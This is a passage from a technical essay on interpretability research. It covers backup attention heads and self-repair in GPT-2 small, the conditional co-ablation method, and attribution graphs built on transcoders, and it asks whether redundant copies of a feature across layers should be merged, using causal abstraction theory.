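For B, the estimate is 0.5, which doesn't reflect its reserve capacity. For A, the estimate depends on how B responds when A's signal weakens slightly. If B's write rises steadily as A's falls, B adds 0.7 for each logit that A loses. The derivative of the output with respect to A is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, the total effect. If B responds only when A's signal drops below some threshold, the derivative is 1 and the estimate is 3, the direct effect. Both cases produce the same outputs in all four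 ablation conditions.

A completely dormant backup can be impossible to identify from such measurements. To prove this, Gong and colleagues construct a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, and let b be the activation of the backup, which is 1 in both cases. The output is

q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Suppose another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but never affects the output. Its derivative and ablation effect are both zero, as they are for the backup. A score that relies only on a component's own activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model therefore cannot rank the backup above n, even though the backup supplies the entire output when q is 0.

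The primary component has the same problem in this example. The derivative of the output with respect to q is 1 − b, which is zero because the backup exactly offsets a small loss of q. A refined method, AtP*, reduces such cancellation by repeating the backward pass and leaving out one layer's contribution each time. This could reveal the primary component, but not the dormant backup, whose derivative is zero even without cancellation.

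### Joint ablation, freezing and averaging

The simplest way to expose redundancy is to remove several components together, as with the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small. For random sets of eleven heads, the loss from removing them together roughly equals the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

It is hard to know which components to remove together. The model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly 490,000 sets of three, and testing all of these would still not show the full effect of removing eleven heads. A counterweight can also make the joint loss greater than the sum of the individual losses, as in the earlier example with E, so a greater joint loss doesn't prove that the model has a backup.

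A second remedy is to hold later components fixed. If a researcher removes A and forces B to keep writing 0.5, the output is 0.5 instead of 2.6. The difference of 2.1 is how much B would have repaired. This takes only one extra run, using activations stored from the intact model.

Gong and colleagues used this method to test the backup heads. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Other components could still change, so they probably compensated for part of the freezing.

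Freezing everything would prevent this, but it would also stop later components from using A's output in the ordinary ways, leaving only the direct effect. The researcher therefore has to decide which responses to allow. Freezing can also make a counterweight look like a backup. A counterweight frozen at its intact value keeps opposing a signal that is no longer there, so the output falls, as it does when a backup is frozen. The researchers compared sets of eight heads, and the set with the largest loss from freezing, 1.97, contained only three of the known backups.

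Shapley values don't depend on choosing a particular set or order, because they average over all of them. The number of combinations doubles with each added head, from 2,048 for eleven heads to about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144, so in practice researchers have to sample. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that Gong and colleagues discuss, averages a component's effect over many combinations. Each random order of 144 heads would need about 144 runs on every prompt. Most of the heads are missing in many of these runs, and it isn't clear how much we can learn about a component's role in normal use from its effect in such a damaged model.

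### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for finding backups, conditional co-ablation. A researcher first specifies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then looks for components whose removal matters more when S is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀, and its probabilities, p.
2. Remove each candidate u on its own and record the change δ_u = z₀ − z_u.
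3. Remove all of S together and record the new logits, z_S.
4. Remove each candidate together with S and record δ_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S+u).
5. Rank the candidates by the growth in their effect.

The score for the last step is

score(u) = E(δ_(u|S)) − E(δ_u)

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. For each prompt, it is

Σ_i p_i (δ_i − δ̄)², with δ̄ = Σ_i p_i δ_i

and the researchers average the result over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the probability of each token in the intact model. Subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all logits, because such a shift doesn't affect the prediction. The calculation needs neither gradients nor a list of correct answers.

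Without the weighting, B scores 2.6² − 0.5² = 6.51. A component that writes 2 logits whether or not A is present scores 2² − 2² = 0, however important it is. A pure counterweight gets a negative score because it has nothing to offset once A is gone. Unlike joint ablation and freezing, the method therefore distinguishes dormant backups from pure counterweights.

When there are several primary components, a backup may respond only if two or three of them are missing. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect, δ_(u|S) − δ_u, equals the sum of the interactions in every pair, triple and larger group that the candidate forms with members of S. One comparison therefore measures the total of these interactions, but not how much each contributes.

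The test used GPT-2 small, 96 prompts and the eight backup heads identified in 2022. Each ranking's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Basis of the ranking | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
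| AtP* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Removing one head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Attribution patching | Difference between the two states | 0.911 |
| AtP* | Difference between the two states | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Difference between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since gradient methods do almost as well when they make the same comparison. The improvement also depends heavily on the choice of S. Replacing the name movers with other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at a similar depth gave an average AUC of only about 0.40 across 16 such sets.

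Despite an AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, although the overall difference between the two rankings wasn't statistically significant.

The starting figure of 0.60 is partly due to the choice of zero ablation. When the researchers replaced each head's output with its mean, single ablation scored 0.75 and conditional co-ablation 0.97. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore selected five likely backups using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. On that set, single ablation scored 0.44 and conditional co-ablation 0.98.

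Some measurements of the intact model can still detect backups, however. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers identified the original eight backups with an AUC of 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time. The ranking did well partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers alone, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation.

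The method takes fairly little compute. After the initial intact run, it requires 283 ablated runs for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 567 for a version that considers only pairs of heads and scores slightly worse. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

Its main limitation is that the primary set must be known in advance. A partial set can be enough, because a single name mover also gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than omitting primary ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74.

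The evidence from larger models is less direct because those models have no established list of backup heads. In the eight other models mentioned earlier, which have up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by each method in turn, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. On average across model families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones. The figure was 6.9 for AtP* and 4.2 for single ablation. Conditional co-ablation scored highest in four of the eight models.

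The damage caused by removing heads is a questionable criterion for identifying backups. In the GPT-2 experiments, the model still chose the correct name 71% of the time without the name movers and the eight known backups. Removing the name movers and eight heads selected by AtP* instead cut this to 18%, even though none of those eight was a known backup. The researchers conclude that a large loss does not identify a backup, because removing unrelated but necessary components also causes a large loss.

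The scores correlated weakly with the repair that individual heads carried out, as measured by freezing. Across twelve combinations of prompt format and primary set, all in GPT-2 small, the correlation was positive in eleven and averaged 0.12. The method is therefore useful for shortlisting heads, but researchers still need to test them.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs for dictionary latents raise similar problems, because researchers hold much of the model fixed when they calculate the edges. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with latents from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and add a fixed error term wherever the latents don't match the original output. The resulting model exactly reproduces every activation on the prompt they are studying.

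They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. When they trace an edge, they also treat the original MLP outputs as constants, so effects can pass through an MLP only via a latent. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. An edge is the source latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so it is a direct effect of one latent on another.

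Compensation appears in such a graph as a negative edge between latents. Suppose A and B are latents and each unit of activation adds one logit. B receives +2.6 from the text and −2.1 from A, so its activation is 0.5. The graph has edges of 3 from A to the output, 0.5 from B to the output and −2.1 from A to B. Adding A's direct effect to its effect through B gives 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, the correct total effect.

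The influence score used to rank and prune nodes does not preserve this result because it ignores the signs of the edges, so A's suppression of B counts as further support for the answer. The score takes the edges' absolute values, scales each node's inputs to sum to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path. A supplies 3/3.5 = 86% of the output directly. It also accounts for 2.1/4.7 = 45% of B's input, which adds 45% of B's 14% share, or about 6%. A's influence is therefore 92%, but removing A would reduce the output by only 26%.

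If A suppressed B completely, B would not appear in the graph, because the graph normally includes only active latents. Backup attention heads can also be missing because their attention patterns are frozen, which prevents them from attending to another name once the name movers are removed.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing latents and measuring the effects in the original model. Because a CLT latent writes to many layers, they first choose a range of layers for the intervention. They then use a procedure they call constrained patching, in which they take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, change the latent's contribution at each layer in the range, and fix the MLP outputs there at the new values. Only MLPs after the range can respond, and attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

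Iterative patching instead recalculates the latents inside the range after each change. This captures more of the indirect effects, but it depends on the dictionary to predict them, and errors build up as the latents are repeatedly decoded and encoded.

The researchers used constrained patching on 20 prompts to test the graphs' predictions. They removed each latent in each graph over a range of three layers, starting with the layer it reads from, and compared its predicted influence on each later latent with the relative change in that latent's activation. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, and few pairs had a high predicted influence but no measured effect. The researchers took the correlation as evidence that the graph was a fairly good guide.

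This result is weaker evidence against compensation than it appears. MLPs within the range could not respond, and attention heads could not change their attention patterns. The measure also divides each change by the latent's original activation, so it excludes latents that were initially inactive. And because the comparison uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish a latent that weakens from one that strengthens to compensate.

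The paper also notes that direct edges are almost certain to pass the test, because the intervention uses the same fixed weights as the graph. If the range ends at the layer where the target latent reads, agreement is guaranteed. Indirect effects are a more demanding test. Suppose the graph shows A activating B and B activating C. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but whether it also weakens C depends on how the model responds.

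In the researchers' comparison of the original model with its CLT-based version, described earlier, predictions of an effect's size became inaccurate much faster than predictions of its direction. Larger dictionaries predicted size less accurately. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible, so the errors can't be attributed to self-repair alone.

### Suppressing a merged latent

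Now suppose A is the layer 5 MLP, B is the layer 6 MLP, and a CLT has merged their writes into one latent. The latent contributes 3 logits at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 6, so the edge from the latent to the output is 3.5. The effect of suppressing the latent depends on where the researcher intervenes and whether layer 6 can respond.

| Intervention | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
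| Suppress at layer 5, leave layer 6 free | 0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Suppress at layer 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Suppress at both layers, with both outputs fixed | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Subtract the latent's write at each layer during an ordinary run | 0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Only the third intervention matches the edge. It correctly measures what the latent contributes in the intact model by preventing layer 6 from adding its extra 2.1. Someone who used this result to predict what happens when layer 5 fails would therefore greatly overestimate the damage.

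In the last row, layer 6 responds to the missing signal by writing 2.6, and the researcher then subtracts the 0.5 that it would have written in the intact model. Ameisen and colleagues advise against this procedure because it can count an effect twice. If layer 6 wrote its 0.5 only because of layer 5's signal, removing that signal would already reduce layer 6's output to 0, and the subtraction would take it to −0.5. The loss would then be 4, which is more than the latent contributed. The procedure can therefore underestimate a latent's contribution when there is a backup and overestimate it when one layer amplifies another.

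Other components can still compensate when a latent is suppressed at all the layers it writes to. Suppose the MLP of layer 9 can also compute the variable, and adds 1 logit when the variable is missing. If the range ends at layer 6, the loss is 2.5 logits instead of 3.5. Extending the range to layer 9 restores the full loss because that MLP's output is now fixed. If the range covers every layer, all the MLP outputs are fixed and the experiment no longer tests how the model reacts.

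A longer range can also make the effect smaller. When the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the latents for "Analytics" contribute mostly through other latents, at layer 13 and later, that promote the letters of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" latents to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range covered more of the latents that pass it on. A loss that grows with the range may reflect compensation, or the latent may also write to the added layers.

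When testing groups of latents in this example, the researchers chose the range that most reduced the correct answer's logit. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the answer, but it favours ranges in which compensation is weak. The reported effects are therefore closer to an upper limit than to the effects that would occur if the whole model could respond.

They also often reversed a latent's activation instead of setting it to zero, because larger changes were sometimes necessary to alter the prediction. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, but a backup could also reduce the effect of setting a latent to zero. In the example, reversing the latent at layer 5 makes that layer write −3. If layer 6 can write no more than 2.6, the output falls to −0.4, and the intervention succeeds even though removing the same write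 lowered the output by only 0.9. Changing the prediction by reversing a latent therefore doesn't show that the model needs that latent.

To measure compensation directly, a researcher can suppress the latent at layer 5 twice, once with layer 6 fixed at its ordinary 0.5 and once with layer 6 free. Suppression lowers the logit by 3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so layer 6 repairs 2.1 logits. Latents that become active only when layer 6 is free are candidates for the backup, and the researcher can remove them together with the original latent, much as conditional co-ablation does with heads. This works only if the dictionary has a latent for what the backup writes. To detect backup heads, the test would also have to leave attention patterns free.

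## Should redundant copies count as one feature

When a crosscoder or a CLT uses one latent for writes at layers 5 and 6, it treats the two writes as a single feature. Researchers give various reasons for wanting this, and together they make an argument with three premises:

1. The copies carry the same variable on the data.
2. An explanation should have one node for each variable.
3. Merging loses no prediction that the explanation is meant to make.

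If all three were true without qualification, separate nodes for the copies would only make an explanation longer.

### Do the copies carry the same variable?

A crosscoder merges two writes when their strengths rise and fall together over its training text. This is good evidence that they carry the same information on similar text, but weaker evidence about what happens under an intervention. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each detect French from the words themselves, and each writes 3d. If an experimenter replaces layer 5's write with its value on an English sentence, layer 6 still writes 3d, so the two writes now differ. They never differed on ordinary text, so the training data could not have shown whether layer 6's write depends on layer 5's.

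Whole networks can have the same problem. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that answers every ordinary input correctly but departs from the proposed algorithm when researchers swap internal values between inputs. Olah similarly worries that a transcoder may match a layer on familiar data through a different mechanism, and then generalise differently.

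Copies also differ in which components can read them. Layer 6 can read what layer 5 wrote, but only layers from 7 onward can read the output of layer 6's MLP. Cancellation can make this difference larger. Patrawala and colleagues point out that when a layer reverses part of the previous layer's output, only the reversing layer had a chance to use that part. Similarly, if layer 5 writes along d and layer 6 writes along a perpendicular direction, a later head that reads only the second direction responds only to layer 6.

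*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that variables at two levels of description should match in both causal role and information content. Redundant copies often carry the same information, at least on ordinary text, but may have different causal roles. The premise is therefore sound as a claim about what the model represents, but much less secure as a claim about what the copies do.

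### One node for each variable

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo supports using one node, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the choice of variables. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson colour caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if either layer's write was enough to make a model choose French vocabulary, "the text is in French" is a better explanation than "layer 5 wrote 3d", which is too specific.

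Someone who wants to stop the model from detecting French needs the more specific description, because they have to know every layer that detects it and can't tell from a single node how many there are.

Lindsey and colleagues scored their crosscoder in two ways that reflect these different purposes, and neither is more correct than the other. Their sparsity penalty measures how simply the dictionary describes each layer, while the number of active latents measures how simply it describes the whole model.

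Defenders of merging can argue that it shortens circuits and leaves fewer duplicates to label. Merging may also not make the latents harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues had not tested this systematically, but their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents.

Defenders of counting the copies as one feature also argue that researchers can still locate each copy. A crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer, which shows where the model writes the variable and how strongly. This is enough to find the writes, but it doesn't show how one write depends on another.

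### Predictions that merging loses

In the French example, parallel computation and amplification can produce the same activations on ordinary text, so a crosscoder would learn the same latent for both. But removing what layer 5 writes leaves 3d under parallel computation and nothing under amplification, and a researcher can't predict which will happen from the decoder vectors.

Separate latents alone would not settle whether layer 6 reads the French words or the 3d from layer 5, because a per-layer transcoder for layer 6 could read either and fit the training data equally well. But with separate nodes, a researcher can draw an arrow from layer 5 to layer 6 once an experiment has shown that it belongs there, which is impossible after the nodes are merged.

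The same loss occurs in real circuits. Gong and colleagues note that a circuit can faithfully explain the intact model and still be incomplete under the intervention used to test it. When they added the heads their method found to such a circuit in GPT-2 small, their measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

An attribution graph describes how the intact model produced one output. If researchers use the graph only for that, a defender could fairly reply that the explanation was never meant to predict ablations, and that it may not matter what layer 6 would have done without layer 5. But researchers also use graphs to choose which latents to suppress, and they test graphs by suppressing latents, so in practice they rely on them to predict the effects of interventions.

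Olah divides concerns about dictionaries into faithfulness (whether they capture the model's real mechanisms) and simplicity. He worries more about faithfulness, and describes a lack of simplicity as more of a burden on understanding. By this standard, leaving duplicates in a graph is usually a smaller fault than merging them, because duplicates take time to read but a merged node can lead someone to expect the wrong result from an ablation.

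### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description is faithful to a complicated system. Geiger and colleagues treat both the neural network and the algorithm proposed to explain it as causal models, in which each variable has a rule that computes it from the others. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables a set of variables in the network, and may leave some network variables unassigned. The sets cannot overlap, but a set can include variables from different layers. Under this theory, the single variable "this text is in French" can therefore correspond to writes at both layer 5 and layer 6.

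Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂. In a network with hand-set weights, four neurons together represent Y₁ and four others represent Y₂.

The researchers test this alignment with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input, but set the four Y₁ neurons to the values they have on a separate source input. Suppose neither pair matches in the base input, so the answer is "true", but the first pair matches in the source input. In the algorithm, changing Y₁ alone changes the answer to "false", so the network's answer should change too if the alignment is correct.

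In general, let τ translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention that has a translation. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

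*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains why the new values are taken from a real input. The input and the algorithm together determine what those values mean. A zero inserted by ablation may have no meaning in the algorithm.

### A joint-swap criterion

This theory suggests a criterion for merging. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the sites where a model writes a variable V. Researchers should merge them if, for any base input x and source input x′, swapping in all their values from x′ acts as a single change of V:

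N(x; s₁ ← s₁(x′), …, sₙ ← sₙ(x′)) = H(x; V ← V(x′))

N is the network's output and H is the algorithm's output. The swap must not change any other variable in the algorithm. For example, replacing the entire residual stream would change V, but it would also change nearly everything else.

The criterion is a special case of the test that Geiger and colleagues define, because they also swap all members of a set together. But experiments often use a single site. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, assigns each variable to features of one hidden vector. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction and replaced it with the stream from another input. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, even when the two inputs came from different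 frequency bands. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have written at that position, so this swap replaces all the earlier copies at once and can't show how many there were.

A control in the same study illustrates why a swap has to include every important site. Inserting another input's stream at layers 0 to 2 never made the output follow that input, presumably because later attention heads could still fetch the original information from other positions.

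*Every Ablation Is a Dose* comes closer to a joint swap across layers, because three of its models have core neurons in two different layers. Giving both neurons their values from the partner statement removed a little over half of the verdict margin. A complete swap would reverse the margin's sign, so this is 27% or 28% of the full change, and the two neurons are only part of the set that would have to change.

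The criterion also has a serious gap, because Geiger and colleagues define the translation only for network states that some input produces. If two copies always agree on real inputs, a state in which layer 5 has its English value and layer 6 its French value doesn't correspond to any value of V. The theory doesn't count this mixed state as an error, but it makes no prediction about it. If six copies are always all on or all off together, the translation is defined for only two of the 64 possible combinations. Ablating one writer usually creates one of the other 62, so we can't infer from a passed joint swap what remains when a single writer fails.

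Ordinary inputs sometimes produce a mixed state, for example when layer 5 fails to detect a French sentence but layer 6 detects it. The translation then gives that state the value "French". If an English sentence produced exactly the same state, the translation would need two values for it, and the merge would fail.

The criterion can also accept too many sites. Adding a neuron that affects nothing doesn't change the result of the joint swap, so researchers should look for the smallest set that works. They also have to decide what kind of translation to allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) includes a proof that constructs translations one layer at a time until an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network. A very flexible translation could do much of the computing itself, and researchers would then learn little about the network from a successful swap. Restricting the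 translation to fixed directions reduces this risk but excludes variables that the model doesn't represent linearly. The theory also doesn't specify how high interchange accuracy must be to justify merging.

### Verdicts on five hard cases

The French example illustrates the criterion. Suppose the stream after layer 6 contains no d on an English sentence and 6d on a French one. A researcher runs the model on the English sentence and inserts the French values at layer 5, layer 6 or both. In the counterweight case, layer 5 writes 8d on French text and layer 6 cancels 2d of it. The table gives the amount of d in the stream after layer 6.

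| Arrangement | Layer 5 swapped | Layer 6 swapped | Both swapped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel writers | 3d | 3d | 6d | Merge |
| Amplifier | 6d | 3d | 6d | Merge, but record that layer 6 depends on layer 5 |
| Dormant backup | 6d | 0 | 6d | Same variable, but list the backup separately |
| Counterweight | 6d | −2d | 6d | One node can cover both writes, but there is only one copy |
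| Two-step chain | 0 | 6d | 6d | Keep separate |

The joint swap always gives 6d because fixing both writes also fixes their sum. It tests whether any component outside the set matters. A researcher also needs the single swaps to tell the five cases apart.

The case for merging is strongest with parallel writers, since neither layer produces the full signal alone. The core neurons in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* seem to be at least partly of this kind. Changing both neurons affected more of the later units than changing either one, and at low doses the joint effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. The paper explains that when only one neuron is held fixed, the other still supplies part of the signal. If the later neuron had only passed on the earlier one's signal, changing the earlier one should have been enough. Merging is also reasonable when each layer holds only a fraction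 of a result, as in the scattered AND network.

If layer 6 amplifies what layer 5 writes, swapping layer 5's value alone is enough, because layer 6 responds to the new value. Both layers write the same variable, so a single node describes what the model represents well, but the explanation also has to record that layer 6 depends on layer 5.

Swapping in the opposite direction shows that the dormant backup matters, although the table makes it look irrelevant. If the researcher runs the French sentence and gives layer 5 its English value, the stream contains no d, and layer 6 responds to the French words by writing 4d. The signal disappears only if the researcher also holds layer 6 at its English value, which is zero. Layer 6 therefore belongs in the set, even though it writes nothing on either sentence in the intact model. Ordinary runs contain no write from layer 6 to merge, so the backup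 needs its own entry, based on an intervention.

A counterweight can pass the joint swap, and a crosscoder can represent it accurately with one latent whose decoder vectors point in opposite directions at the two layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that their correction mechanism helps explain the advantage of transcoders over SAEs, especially transcoders that span adjacent layers. One latent could then describe both a write and its partial reversal. That latent still wouldn't be evidence of two copies, and it would fit poorly wherever the counterweight's opposition comes partly from sources other than the core, because the strengths of the core and the counterweight would then vary separately.

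A two-step chain can pass too. Layer 5 writes that the latest word is French, and layer 6 uses this to work out the language of the text. If nothing else reads layer 5's write, swapping both has the same effect as swapping layer 6 alone, so layer 5 is unnecessary in the set. Causal abstraction lets an algorithm omit an intermediate step and connect its causes directly to its effects, but omitting a step is different from calling it a copy of the result. An explanation that omits the step can't predict the effect of changing it, as with the intermediate values in the XOR network.

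### A two-level description

These verdicts suggest keeping one variable for the whole model, with a separate entry for each layer's copy. None of the works discussed here defends this proposed two-level description of redundant features, though its parts exist in the literature.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. Merging the variables for layers 5 and 6 produces a single variable whose value is still a pair, such as (3, 3). Merging values then replaces the pair with "French". Their example is bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merging the variables for one list position across all the passes produces a variable that contains the full history of that position. Merging its values then keeps only the element that ends up there.

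A two-level description would keep the result of both merges. The upper level would record that the text is in French, and the lower level would give the strength and direction of each layer's write. Crosscoder decoder vectors already provide something like this lower level, but the ratio between layers is fixed for each latent across all inputs. The lower-level entries would need separate activations, as per-layer latents have, to record that only layer 6 detected French in a particular sentence.

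They would also have to record how each copy responds when others are missing. In the earlier example, A writes 3 logits and B writes 0.5. From these two numbers alone, we would expect 0.5 logits to remain after removing A, but 2.6 remain. If we also record that B rises to 2.6 without A, we can predict the output for all four combinations of keeping or removing A and B. Splitting a merged latent into two wouldn't add this information.

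Recording every response soon becomes impractical, because sixteen copies have 65,536 combinations of present and missing copies. Gong and colleagues divide the effect of a joint ablation into terms for single components, pairs, triples and larger groups. Keeping only the single and pair terms would reduce the list to 16 + 120 = 136 numbers, but it could miss a backup that responds only when two other copies are missing.

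The additional measurements probably aren't worth the effort for most latents, but they would be more useful for a circuit that someone plans to edit or suppress. A reasonable test would be to measure the entries from single and pair removals, then check whether they predict the effect of removing three or more copies better than the decoder vectors alone do.
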